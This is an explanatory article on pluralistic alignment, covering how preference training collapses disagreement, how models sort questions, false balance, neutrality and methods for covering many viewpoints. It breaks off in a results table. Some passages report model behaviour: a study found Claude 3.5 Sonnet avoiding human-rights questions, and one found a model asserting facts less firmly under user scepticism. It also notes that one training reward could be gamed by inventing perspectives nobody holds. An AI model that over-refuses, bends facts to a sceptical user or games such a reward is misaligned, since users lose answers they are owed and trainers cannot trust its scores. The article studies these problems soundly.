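# Personalising AI answers or presenting several: how a model should serve people who disagree

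## Three ways an AI can answer people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to build AI systems that serve people with differing values and views, instead of fitting everyone to one averaged preference. It is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and it deals mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of what people ask a chatbot has an undisputed answer, such as the boiling point of water, but they also ask questions their neighbours would answer differently, such as whether their city should close streets to cars or how strict to be with a teenager.

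When people disagree about a question, a developer can have the AI handle it in three main ways. The AI can set out all the reasonable answers, answer from one specified perspective (which may be the user's own), or give each answer as often as some population gives it. The usual method of training chatbots aims at none of these, and the three designs are best understood as responses to it.

### How preference training settles a disagreement

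That usual method is preference training, or RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Developers show a rater a prompt and two candidate responses, and the rater picks the better one. The developers use many such picks to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of responses raters tend to pick. Then they adjust the chatbot until its responses score well. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard practice as training the reward model on all the raters' picks pooled together.

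The Bradley–Terry formula usually connects scores to picks. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a wider gap predicts a more lopsided one.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B. The formula fits when A scores ln(60/40), or about 0.41, more than B. Anyone could recover the 60/40 split from that gap, but a chatbot that maximises its average score ignores it. A scores higher whoever is asking, so the chatbot outputs A every time, including to the 40% who prefer B. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that a 51 to 49 split would have the same result. Researchers call this preference collapse.

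Real training is less extreme, because developers normally add a penalty (the KL penalty) for drifting away from the model they started with. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the relation between scores and outputs under that penalty, which can be applied to the 60/40 case. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, then with a penalty weight of 1 the trained model gives A 60% of the time, which happens to match the raters' split. With a weight of 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and A appears 98% of the time. How often the minority's answer appears therefore depends on the penalty weight, which the raters didn't choose, and on how often the starting model gave B.

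Pooling raters' judgments hides disagreement between them. Once the raters' names are removed from the data, 60 people who always prefer A and 40 who always prefer B look the same as 100 identical people who each pick A six times in ten. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that shaped a judgment but is missing from the reward model's data. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. When asked for feedback, most of them prefer to read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but badly harms the few who needed the grant to afford college.

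The case is hypothetical, but it exposes a second gap in the data. A pick records which response someone preferred, but not how much it mattered to them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes what is learned from such picks as a utility function for a "mythical" representative user, and examines how far serving that user falls short of serving the real ones on average. A better fitting method cannot solve this, because users' true average utility cannot in general be learned from anonymous comparisons. Earlier work proved this, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves it again.

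*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets that developers use for preference training. Setting aside ties and cases where everyone's preference was slight, raters split over which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Reward models trained on the data favoured one response about as decisively when raters had split as when they had agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote did not solve this problem. Most of the splits concerned matters like length, format and how to read a vague request. The study is therefore good evidence that reward models treat differences in taste as noise, but weaker evidence about moral and political disagreement, which made up little of the data.

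### The roadmap's three definitions

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues introduced the field's vocabulary in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). They objected that preference training fits models to an average and discards human variation as noise, and they defined three things a model could do instead. In their notation, M is the model, x is the question and y is an answer.

The first way is Overton pluralism, which means presenting the full range of reasonable answers. In political science, the "Overton window" is the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The roadmap uses the term for W(x), the set of all reasonable answers to a question x. An answer is reasonable, as distinct from provably correct, if there is some but inconclusive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if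 M(x) = W(x), meaning that it gives every answer in the window and no others. It can give them as separate responses or combine them in one.

Steerable pluralism adds an input a, an attribute that someone wants the model to reflect, such as a school of philosophy, a culture or a single value. The model is steerable if, for each attribute a on an agreed list A, the answer M(x, a) is consistent with a or follows from it. To set the list, the developer has to decide which perspectives the model may adopt, and hateful ones are the obvious candidates for exclusion.

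Distributional pluralism means matching the distribution of answers in a group of people G. The model succeeds if it is as likely to give answer y to a prompt x as members of G are, which Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, write as P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x). Its main uses in the roadmap are simulating a population and trying out surveys. For other uses the definition is awkward, because it implies that a harmful opinion common in G should also be common in the output, unless the developer also screens answers for reasonableness.

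These definitions don't show that any of the three is good for users, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledged. They thought each suited different settings, and that one model might be unable to satisfy all three at once. Sorensen's later dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), reports that other researchers have widely adopted the framework, and both of the 2026 surveys of pluralistic alignment that appear below organise their material around it.

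### One question, three answers

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their invented population, 50% want to expand them broadly (A), 30% want to expand them with exemptions (B), and 20% want to keep current access (C).

A system that presents the range gives every resident all three positions, with the reasons for each. It need not mention the percentages, but it fails if it leaves out C or includes a position that hardly anyone defends. Whether C belongs is arguable, since it qualifies only if a fifth of the city counts as a significant part of the population. Shetty and colleagues restate the test as agreement by the majority. If that is read strictly and people are counted only for their first choice, none of the three positions would qualify.

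A steerable system needs to be given a perspective. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of prioritising access for people with limited mobility. The system then bases its answer on that priority, and might well arrive at B, with exemptions for disabled drivers and door-to-door transport. The answer should follow from the priority, regardless of how many residents share it.

A system that matches the distribution gives one position per reply, chosen at random. If 1,000 residents ask, about 500 get A, 300 get B and 200 get C. Someone who reads a single reply can't tell from it that the other positions exist, so the pluralism is visible only across all the replies.

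Preference training could instead give all the residents B, even though more of them like A best. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which here means the average share of people who prefer an answer over each of the others. The rule depends on second choices, so suppose that everyone in the A and C camps ranks the compromise B second, and that B's supporters split evenly between A and C. Then A ties with B at 50–50, A beats C by 65 to 35, and B beats C by 80 to 20. B's average is 65%, A's is 57.5% and C's is 27.5%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, and a chatbot that simply maximises the score gives all 1,000 residents the position that 30% of them like best. A compromise may be just what a city council needs, but nobody in the process chose the averaging rule that produced this one, and the residents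 who read it learn nothing about the other two positions.

### Tailoring to one person

Pooled training uses a score r(x, y), which depends on the question x and the response y. Tailoring, or personalisation, makes the score depend on the user too. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) write this score as r(x, y, u), where u is a particular person. They define the goal as finding, for each person, the way of responding that earns the highest expected score from that person. This removes the conflict in the 60/40 case because each person gets the answer they prefer, whether A or B.

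A developer rarely builds a whole model per person. More often there is one model, and information about the user goes in alongside the question. *PrefReward* (2026) has a compact formula for this, ŷ = M(x, H_u), where H_u is a stored record of the user's past inputs and texts and ŷ is the output. (The aim there is to imitate the user's writing style, in a product review for instance. Xie and colleagues keep such imitation apart from their own subject, which is answering people in a way that suits them.)

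The formula has the same form as M(x, a), with the user's history in place of the attribute, so *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani prefer to call it a neighbouring field. The classification matters less than how the system learns which perspective to take. A tester can compare the answer with the request when a user states the perspective she wants, but a system that infers it from her history may answer from the wrong one. Someone with a long record of questions about bicycles might get the case for A, though she drives her disabled father to hospital every week and supports B.

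Predicting individuals' views accurately is also weak evidence that a system represents a population. A tailoring system that predicts the view of every A and B supporter in the city correctly and gets every C supporter wrong is 80% accurate, yet one of the three positions is missing from its output. If the testers had recruited only A and B supporters, its accuracy would have been 100%. Conversely, a system that reproduces the 50/30/20 split perfectly still gives a C supporter her own view only one time in five, because it has no information about her. Individual predictions can represent the population, but only if the people tested are a fair sample of it.

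### Whose views count

A claim that a system "represents" people is incomplete without a reference population, the people whose judgments decide whether the system has succeeded. Residents of the city centre and commuters from the suburbs might split quite differently over car-free streets, in which case a model that matches one group will not match the other. Sorensen and colleagues asked of general-purpose chatbots, "who is the target distribution?", but did not answer the question.

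Naming a large population is not always enough, because a model can match the population's overall answers and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani show this with two groups of equal size answering a yes-or-no question. In the first group 80% say yes, and in the second 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall figure of 50% right, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points within each group. Checking smaller groups would expose the error, but they have fewer respondents, which makes the estimates less precise. A survey of 1,000 residents may include only a few dozen people over 70 who have trouble walking.

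Presenting the range needs a reference population as much as matching does, even though it involves no percentages. A coverage score, which measures how many of people's viewpoints a response includes, depends on who proposed the viewpoints on the list and who judged them defensible. Preference training also has a reference population, the raters. In the Pell Grant case, the raters were customers who happened to be well off.

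Wu and Bodhwani mapped the research by the two questions, which design and whose views. They collected 70 works that were public by 14 October 2026 and found 29 that both pursued one of the three designs and tested it against an identifiable group of real people. Some of the 29 counted more than once, which gave 38 entries: 18 for matching the distribution, 16 for steerable pluralism and 4 for presenting the range. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the counts describe this sample, not the whole field. Their entry rules exclude work on tailoring to individuals unless it also tests against a larger group, so the 16 entries for steerable pluralism leave out much of the research on personalisation. The shortage of work on presenting the range looks more reliable, since Shetty and colleagues also noticed it in their own survey. All four entries for that design treat the population as a single block. Wu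 and Bodhwani found no eligible study that tested whether answers cover the views that people in a particular country, or a particular part of society, hold or consider defensible.

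## Deciding what kind of question has been asked

The three designs are ways of handling disagreement, but many questions involve none. A system that presented a range of views on every question would do so even when asked for the boiling point of water. A developer therefore needs a way to sort questions before choosing a design. Researchers classify questions differently, but six kinds cover most of what people ask.

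| Kind of question | Example | What settles it | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Does human activity warm the climate? | Evidence that is already conclusive | One answer |
| Disputed fact | How much traffic would a new tram line remove? | Evidence that is still incomplete | The rival estimates, with the support for each |
| Value disagreement | Should the city close streets to cars? | Nothing that everyone accepts | One of the three designs |
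| Fact that depends on the user | Can I take this painkiller? | The user's medical history | A question back, or an answer for each case |
| Taste | Which film should I watch tonight? | What the user enjoys | A tailored suggestion |
| Ambiguous question | When did the war end? | What the user meant | A question back, or a stated assumption |

A user's circumstances are easy to confuse with the user's values, because two people who differ in either may need different answers. But two people who live under different laws and ask whether they may secretly record a phone call do not disagree, since each would accept that the other's answer is correct where the other lives. A system that knows where a user lives should use that information. The user's opinions should not affect the answer, and testers can check whether they do.

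Ambiguous questions also get varied answers, but listing perspectives doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The data filter in *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) separates questions that call for an opinion from incomplete ones, such as a question that refers to "this" without saying what "this" is.

Researchers often give a language model written instructions and have it do the sorting. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), the model divides posts from a debate forum into propositions of fact, value and policy. A proposition of fact is one that evidence could in principle resolve, whether or not it is true, so "GMO foods are harmful to human health" counts as one. *VAL-Bench* (2025) uses a model to find issues on which people disagree because of their values, priorities, interpretations or interests, and not just because someone has the facts wrong. *Towards Cross-lingual Values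 Judgment* (2026) also considers where an answer holds, to separate universal truths from local norms and controversial issues. For instance, whether to tip a waiter has a fairly definite answer in each country, but the answer differs between countries.

A single request can raise several kinds of question at once. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) imagine a hospital compliance officer who wants a quick briefing for the board about a suspected data leak. They propose that the system first apply the legal and privacy limits, then ask whether the officer has authorisation and whether the leak is confirmed, and then address the differing interests of patients, board and contractor. The order matters because the missing facts may determine whose views are relevant.

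### Correct answers and reasonable ones

In their roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues try to draw the most important of these distinctions by defining correct and reasonable answers. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. A reasonable answer needs only some evidence, or the agreement of "significant swaths of the population". Developers may add other restrictions, for example on safety grounds.

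Both definitions accept anything that passes either an evidence test or a popularity test, and the popularity test causes trouble in each. Most people once agreed that the Sun went round the Earth, so the popularity test would have made that a correct answer. Under the other definition, a falsehood with fewer believers can still count as reasonable. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, noted that about 97% of scientific reports supported human-caused warming while a substantial segment of the public did not believe in it. A substantial segment is surely a significant swath, so denial of human-caused warming would fall within the window.

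Sorensen and colleagues were thinking of questions that have no established correct answer, but their definitions don't rule out other answers when a correct one exists. A developer can fix this by having the model check for a correct answer first and present the range of reasonable answers only if there is none.

It would be simpler to drop the popularity test. Philosophers of education have long argued about this, because teachers face the same choice. According to *What is a controversial issue?* (2012), teachers should steer students towards the right answer on settled issues but not on controversial ones. Tes, a magazine for teachers, reports that the most common approach may be the "behavioural criterion", under which an issue is controversial, roughly, if people disagree about it. By that standard, a handful of Holocaust deniers would be enough to make the Holocaust controversial.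 In 2008 Michael Hand instead proposed an "epistemic criterion", under which an issue is open only if reason and evidence can be used to defend more than one answer, regardless of how many people hold each. He defends it against its critics in *Revisited* (2025).

An evidence test works well for factual questions, such as those about vaccines, but badly for values. Suppose 2% of a country believes, on religious grounds, that nobody should work on a Saturday. No experiment supports or undermines this belief, so it can't pass the evidence test, and it is too rare to pass the popularity test. Yet a system advising one of these people on a job with weekend shifts would serve her badly if it ignored her belief. Systems would do better to use evidence to decide which factual claims belong in an answer, and support among people to decide which values do. That leaves open how much support is enough,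 and from whom.

### Where to draw the window

Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and then asking people which of the answers are reasonable. Researchers would keep those that pass a minimum level of support. *SOLAR* (2025), which models the moral judgments of Reddit users, borrows a threshold from one of the site's forums, where a case is controversial if the majority verdict has less than 70% of the votes.

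Any threshold creates such pairs, and sampling error makes them worse. With 1,000 respondents, a view that exactly 5% of people hold will usually come out between 3.6% and 6.4%, so it would miss a 5% threshold in nearly half of surveys. The Saturday rule would almost never pass. A poll also can't reveal a view missing from its list, however diverse the respondents are. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want datasets to record who proposed each viewpoint, who judged it defensible and where the judges disagreed.

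Experts can rule out a falsehood that half the public believes. Sorensen and colleagues worry that expert judgment is hard to scale up, but its limited authority seems the bigger problem. An epidemiologist knows how much a lockdown slows an infection, but has no special authority on how much liberty that is worth. Emily Robertson, as summarised by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, distinguishes disputes among experts alone from disputes between experts and a large part of the public. In the second kind, polls and expert panels set different ranges of acceptable answers.

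The easiest method is for the developer to list answers that the system must not present as reasonable, and to have a second model check whether a response implies any of them. This needs no survey, but it replaces the public's judgment with the developer's, which is one reason developers' published rules matter. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects to listing acceptable views at all: "what counts as 'reasonable,' and for whom?" It proposes attaching views to social roles instead of offering anonymous alternatives. An answer about car-free streets, for example, would give a shopkeeper's view and a wheelchair user's view. Someone still has to choose the roles, but readers can see whose view they are getting.

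### False balance

A model that presents too wide a range of answers will probably create false balance, where two positions appear comparable although the evidence heavily favours one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do this. Journalists call this remedy weight-of-evidence reporting, and psychologists have tested it on readers and viewers with mixed results.

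Koehler's participants saw a table showing exactly how many experts took each side of an issue. The experts were film critics in some studies and economists in others. Some participants saw only the table, while others also read one comment from each side and knew how he had selected the comments. Those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts largely agreed and issues on which they were split. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even where agreement was high. The experiments show that two short quotations can blur the weight of evidence even when readers have the exact numbers. They don't show that stating the weight of evidence is useless, since every participant saw the table. Koehler also told The Narwhal, a Canadian news outlet, that an issue like a carbon tax is complicated by strong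 beliefs that people don't have about films.

Stating what most experts think may work better than leaving readers to infer it from a table. Northwestern University (2022) reports an experiment by Megan Imundo and David Rapp in which emphasising the expert consensus led readers to give less weight to climate change deniers, even when an article presented both sides.

*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports tests of two other methods on 887 people, who watched a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. Seating five advocates of the science opposite one denier, instead of three opposite three, had no detectable benefit. Warning viewers about false balance before the debate reduced the damage the denier did to their attitudes. Schmid and colleagues limit this conclusion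 to highly educated people such as students.

None of these people were reading a chatbot's answer, but the results suggest that a chatbot should say plainly what the evidence shows and avoid giving the two sides matching paragraphs. They also suggest that a percentage beside each view may not be enough.

A model can also drift into false balance because the user sounds doubtful. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) looked for this in 135,000 responses from three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that the models did not retreat. When a user was strongly sceptical about climate change, Llama's rate of language asserting the consensus nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185 on Cheon's index. On vaccines, however, the same model rebutted myths less firmly when the user was sceptical. After five turns of mounting pressure about the climate, it stated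 basic facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly. The finding may not carry over to the leading chatbots, which are much larger, but it shows that a model that behaves well on one settled topic may not do so on another.

### Splitting a mixed question

Many political questions, such as "Does a carbon tax work, and should my country adopt one?", have a settled part and an open part. A system that treats the whole question as settled, or the whole question as open, will mishandle one of them.

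The word "work" is ambiguous. It could mean that the tax cuts emissions, that it cuts them more cheaply than regulation would, or that it raises money. Suppose the user means emissions. The question rests on a settled fact, that human activity is warming the climate. How much a given tax would cut emissions is also a factual question. Researchers can estimate the answer by studying places that have introduced such a tax, but the estimate will have a margin of error. What the tax would cost this user depends on her car, her heating and her country.

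People can agree on what the tax would do and still disagree about whether it should be adopted. Two people might both accept that it would cut emissions by 10% and cost a typical rural household $300 a year (both figures are invented). One thinks this is a fair price for protecting future generations, while the other thinks it is wrong to charge people who have no bus to take instead. A better study might settle a disagreement about whether the cut would be 10% or 1%, but it would not settle this one. A practical way to find the value part of a question is to assume the facts are settled and ask whether people would still disagree.

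Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made the same distinction when they chose 20 issues for a study of political answers. They wanted questions like "Do you favor carbon taxes?" rather than "Is climate change occurring?"

A good response would therefore state the warming as fact, give the estimated effect with its uncertainty, and present a range of views only on whether the tax is worth it. It would still need to present those views if a poll showed that 60% of a country supported a carbon tax. That result would be a fact about people's values, and, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, learning what people believe is different from deciding how a system should act on it. Facts and values can never be separated completely, because even choosing to mention the cost to rural households and not the cost of flooding reflects a view about what matters.

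### How well models sort and count

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) presents a decision tree for matching political questions to types of response. "Where can I vote?" is easy to classify, but "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is harder because developers can interpret the questions in the tree differently.

Fisher and colleagues also tested whether models hedge when they shouldn't, using 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for which they wanted a direct answer. GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about today's systems. The standard is also debatable, since the researchers call their choice of desired responses subjective, and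 a balanced answer about human rights counts as a mistake only if someone has first decided that the matter is settled.

Bao and colleagues wrote 91 synthetic prompts that contained a conflict between objectives, a disagreement over norms or a gap in the information. Of the 364 responses from four models, 13.7% recognised the difficulty and handled it suitably, or 27.2% if partial successes are counted. They present the exercise as a demonstration that ordinary scoring misses such failures, not as a ranking of models.

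Even after a model identifies a value disagreement, it must be able to tell one view from another. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a website where users arrange arguments for and against a claim. They had GPT-4o rewrite each opinion five times in the style of Reddit comments, and built three tasks from the resulting 3,810 texts.

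| Task | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a passage | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Match a rewritten argument to its original opinion | 85.4% | 90.6% |
| Say which side a mixed passage favours overall | 76.4% | 85.6% |

The most common counting error was treating a reworded opinion as a new one. On the 47 passages that all 12 models got wrong, 71.5% of the predictions were too high. On the third task, models tended to misread texts that made concessions. If a text admitted some health risks of cannabis before arguing for legalisation, a model could read it as opposing legalisation. Of the 34 passages that every model got wrong, 20 had this structure.

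The tested models are of GPT-4o's generation or smaller, and newer ones may well do better, so the human scores are the more lasting result. People counted the opinions correctly less than half the time, and their average error, 1.01 opinions, was slightly larger than the best model's 0.94. "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" and "Trophy hunting benefits local communities" are separate opinions on Kialo, but another editor might have merged them. Any score for how many viewpoints a response covers, such as OvertonBench's, has the same uncertainty about what counts as one viewpoint.

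### Why full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can fully achieve political neutrality, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. If they are right, even careful sorting of questions cannot make a system fully neutral. In their view, the aim of neutrality itself affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility, moderation is also a political position, and silence helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm success either, they say, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. They also cite technical obstacles, including biased training data, biased raters and randomness in a model's output. Because of that randomness, a model that is neutral on average could still give a biased reply.

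The technical obstacles show only that neutrality is out of reach with present methods. The theoretical obstacles are stronger, but how strong depends on how strictly neutrality is defined. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. He held that neutrality of effect was impossible, so nobody could satisfy all three. A developer can try not to favour either side in a vote on car-free streets, but can't promise that the model's answers won't affect the result.

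Fisher and colleagues still think neutrality is worth approximating, and quote Joseph Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree". They argue that an even-handed system leaves people freer to make up their own minds, and that it is hard to know which viewpoint is best. They concede that users may prefer a system that shares their opinions, that long lists of views can overload them, and that equal treatment can mean including poor information.

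They list eight ways to approximate neutrality. A single response can refuse, offer related information without answering, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label the bias. A whole system can treat every user alike, mirror each user's leanings, or publish an account of its biases. A market can contain many systems with different leanings. The list includes both presenting several views and personalising answers. It also includes opposites, treating every user alike and mirroring each one, so a developer who has decided only to be neutral has not yet chosen a design.

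Stray and colleagues avoid the philosophical problem by defining neutrality in terms of how much each side of an issue approves of a response. They first keep only the responses for which no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They then define the neutral response as the remaining one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

In their study, 7,434 Americans rated responses on the 20 issues. A response with one short paragraph for each side came closest to this ideal on 12 of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, its approval averaged 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal side, compared with 0.74 and 0.75 for responses that argued the reader's own side. The gap was wider on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for one that took their side.

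Approval is also different from coverage. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between how many viewpoints a model's answers cover and how politically neutral they are. Approval cannot replace the sorting step either, because Stray and colleagues removed purely factual questions before they began. They expect having to satisfy both sides to encourage accuracy on such questions too, but they have not tested this. Some participants rejected the sorting even for the issues the researchers chose. One wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

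## Presenting several answers and checking that they cover the range

Once a system has recognised that a question depends on values, a developer who wants it to present the range of views still needs a way to produce them. The developer can ask the model for several views, sample many answers and merge them, consult extra models trained on different communities' writing, or reward the model during training for including more views. The developer then has to check the result against a list of the views people really hold, and drawing up that list has proved about as hard as producing the answers.

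### Asking and sampling

The simplest method is to ask the model for several perspectives. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) gave models of the time the instruction "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives." The gains were unreliable, and the responses often followed the template "on one hand", "on the other", "therefore", which has room for only two views even when people hold more.

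Newer models do better. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) scored responses to moral situations from 0 to 100 by how strongly they implied each perspective on a reference list. Instructing Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to give several perspectives raised its score from 21.0 to 27.3. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2 with the instruction, which still leaves much of the list out.

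A developer can instead ask the same question many times and have a model merge the answers into one. The merging can go wrong, since the models that Nie and colleagues tested often mistook a reworded opinion for a new one. The bigger problem is that the answers may vary little to begin with. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, changes the wording of the answers more than the opinions they express.

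Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, showed this with reviews of 100 books. They took 1,000 human reviews of each book from Goodreads, grouped the sentences by topic, and described each review by its mix of topics. They then sorted the mixes into five "perspectives" per book. For example, two reviewers of a thriller might both mention the heroine and the ending, but one writes mostly about the heroine and the other mostly about how the ending disappointed him.

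Five models then wrote reviews of the same books. When each review came from a different invented persona, a small Gemini 2.5 model covered 98% of the human topics but only 34% of the human perspectives. Across all models and settings, coverage of perspectives ranged from 28.5% to 51.6%, while a fresh set of human reviews reached 97.6%. Raising the temperature added at most about eight percentage points.

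A mix of topics only roughly represents an opinion, and the researchers fixed the number of perspectives at five. Even so, the result is a good reason not to judge the range of opinions by counting topics. A response about car-free streets can cover shops, buses, air quality and wheelchair access and still support only the view that more streets should be closed.

### Why near-identical candidates defeat preference training

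Lack of variety also spoils the data that developers use for preference training. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared what people want with what models offer. The researchers recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and showed each person 20 everyday prompts with four responses to each. They had chosen three of the four responses to differ in values along dimensions known from cross-national surveys. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and another from "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression.

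People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, from traditional to secular and from survival-minded to self-expressive. Nearly all the responses from the 21 models that answered the same prompts in English leaned secular and self-expressive, but only 41% of people's preference scores fell in that region. A set of four responses from one model, the usual number to show a rater, included a traditional response 15% of the time and a survival-minded one 30% of the time.

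Drawing more samples is an inefficient way to cover the range. If each response has a 4% chance of being traditional, four independent draws have a 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%, chance of including at least one traditional response. Raising that chance to 60% would take 23 draws, which is more than a rater can be expected to read for a question about holiday plans.

Similar candidates harm training because a pick records only a preference among the responses shown. In one of the study's examples, a user writes that she is struggling with a loss. If she is religious and all four candidates offer secular comfort, she picks whichever reads best. In the Bradley–Terry formula, her pick gives information about the difference in score between two secular responses. Even a million more such picks would not show whether she would have preferred a response that spoke of her faith. Recruiting more varied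 raters does not help either, because they too can choose only from the responses shown. Zhang and colleagues tried four standard methods of steering or training on PRISM, a dataset with unusually diverse raters and responses from 21 models, and all four had difficulty learning preferences along these dimensions.

Asking one model for the whole set at once, with the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," did help. Each response depends on the earlier ones, so a second secular response becomes less likely after the first. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling. It raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-minded response from 30% to 53%. Training data from one model sampled this way was better for learning the missing preferences than independent samples from 21 models. The researchers then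 used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries.

So the models could write the missing responses but left them out by default. The figures are approximate, because a GPT-4o judge classified the responses and agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time. The instruction also lets the model decide which values count as diverse, and 40% of the sets still had no traditional response.

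### Consulting community models

To get the missing views from outside the main model, Feng and colleagues trained six copies of a small open model, Mistral-7B, each on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news or social media. When a user asks a question, each copy writes a comment. The main model then receives the question and all six comments, with an instruction to use the comments in its response. Because the main model works as a summariser, it can be a commercial model whose internals the developer can't access.

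The system was tested on a dataset that lists the values at stake in various situations. Another model checked what share of those values each response reflected. That share was 27.8% higher than with the best alternative when Llama 2 13B was the main model, and 50.3% higher with ChatGPT. Human annotators and GPT-4 also picked the system's responses as the more pluralistic ones more often than those of any alternative, though the annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

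Wu and Bodhwani point out that the summariser in any such assembly cannot recover a perspective that none of the component models supplies. Six models of American-style left, centre and right might all miss the religious objection to working on a Saturday. Someone has to notice the gap before it can be filled by training a seventh model on writing from a community that holds this objection and adding it to the other six, which costs much less than retraining the main model.

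By 2026, the system of community models had lost its lead in raw scores. When Fu and colleagues rebuilt it with a newer summariser, it scored 39.2 on their test, the same as GPT-5.4 given a plain instruction. The stronger case for community models now is that a developer can see where each view came from and deliberately add others.

### Rewarding coverage in training

Fu and colleagues trained small models to give several perspectives without being instructed to. Their method, OP-GRPO, starts from ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 perspectives on a smaller number of social situations. A language model had written the perspectives and people had reviewed them, but many repeated each other. The researchers removed duplicates and had a model add new perspectives until each situation had at least five. The share of examples without redundant perspectives rose from 48.0% to 90.8%.

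A mid-sized model then wrote 16,000 sample responses in a fixed format, a list of named perspectives followed by a readable summary, and the small models learned to imitate them. After that came reinforcement learning on 12,000 examples. For each situation the model writes a group of responses, a program scores every one, and training makes the above-average responses more likely. The score is

R = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format.

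Coverage is the share of the reference perspectives that the response matches. Uniqueness is the share of its listed perspectives that remain after near-duplicates are merged, and format is worth up to 0.2. (In practice the program awards coverage and uniqueness in steps.)

To match the listed perspectives to the references, a text-comparison model rates the similarity of every possible pair. A pair counts only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity passes a threshold. Both are then removed from the pool. Without this rule, several perspectives that restate one idea could all match the same reference. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 on the five-perspective situations when trained with the rule and 39.4 when trained without it.

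The training discourages a model from repeating perspectives but not from inventing them. Suppose a situation has five reference perspectives, and a correctly formatted response lists five distinct perspectives and matches four of the references. Its reward is 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 = 1.7. If the model adds a sixth perspective that repeats an earlier one, uniqueness drops to 5/6 and a repetition penalty cancels the format reward, so the total falls to 1.45. If the sixth is instead a view that nobody holds, it matches no reference and duplicates nothing, so the reward stays at 1.7.

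The table compares the trained models with instructed ones on the researchers' own test and on an adapted version of OvertonBench, a benchmark that takes its viewpoints from a survey of Americans.

| System | Own test (0–100) | OvertonBench (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instructed | 24.1 | 0.295 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 43.9 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instructed | 27.2 | 0.326 |
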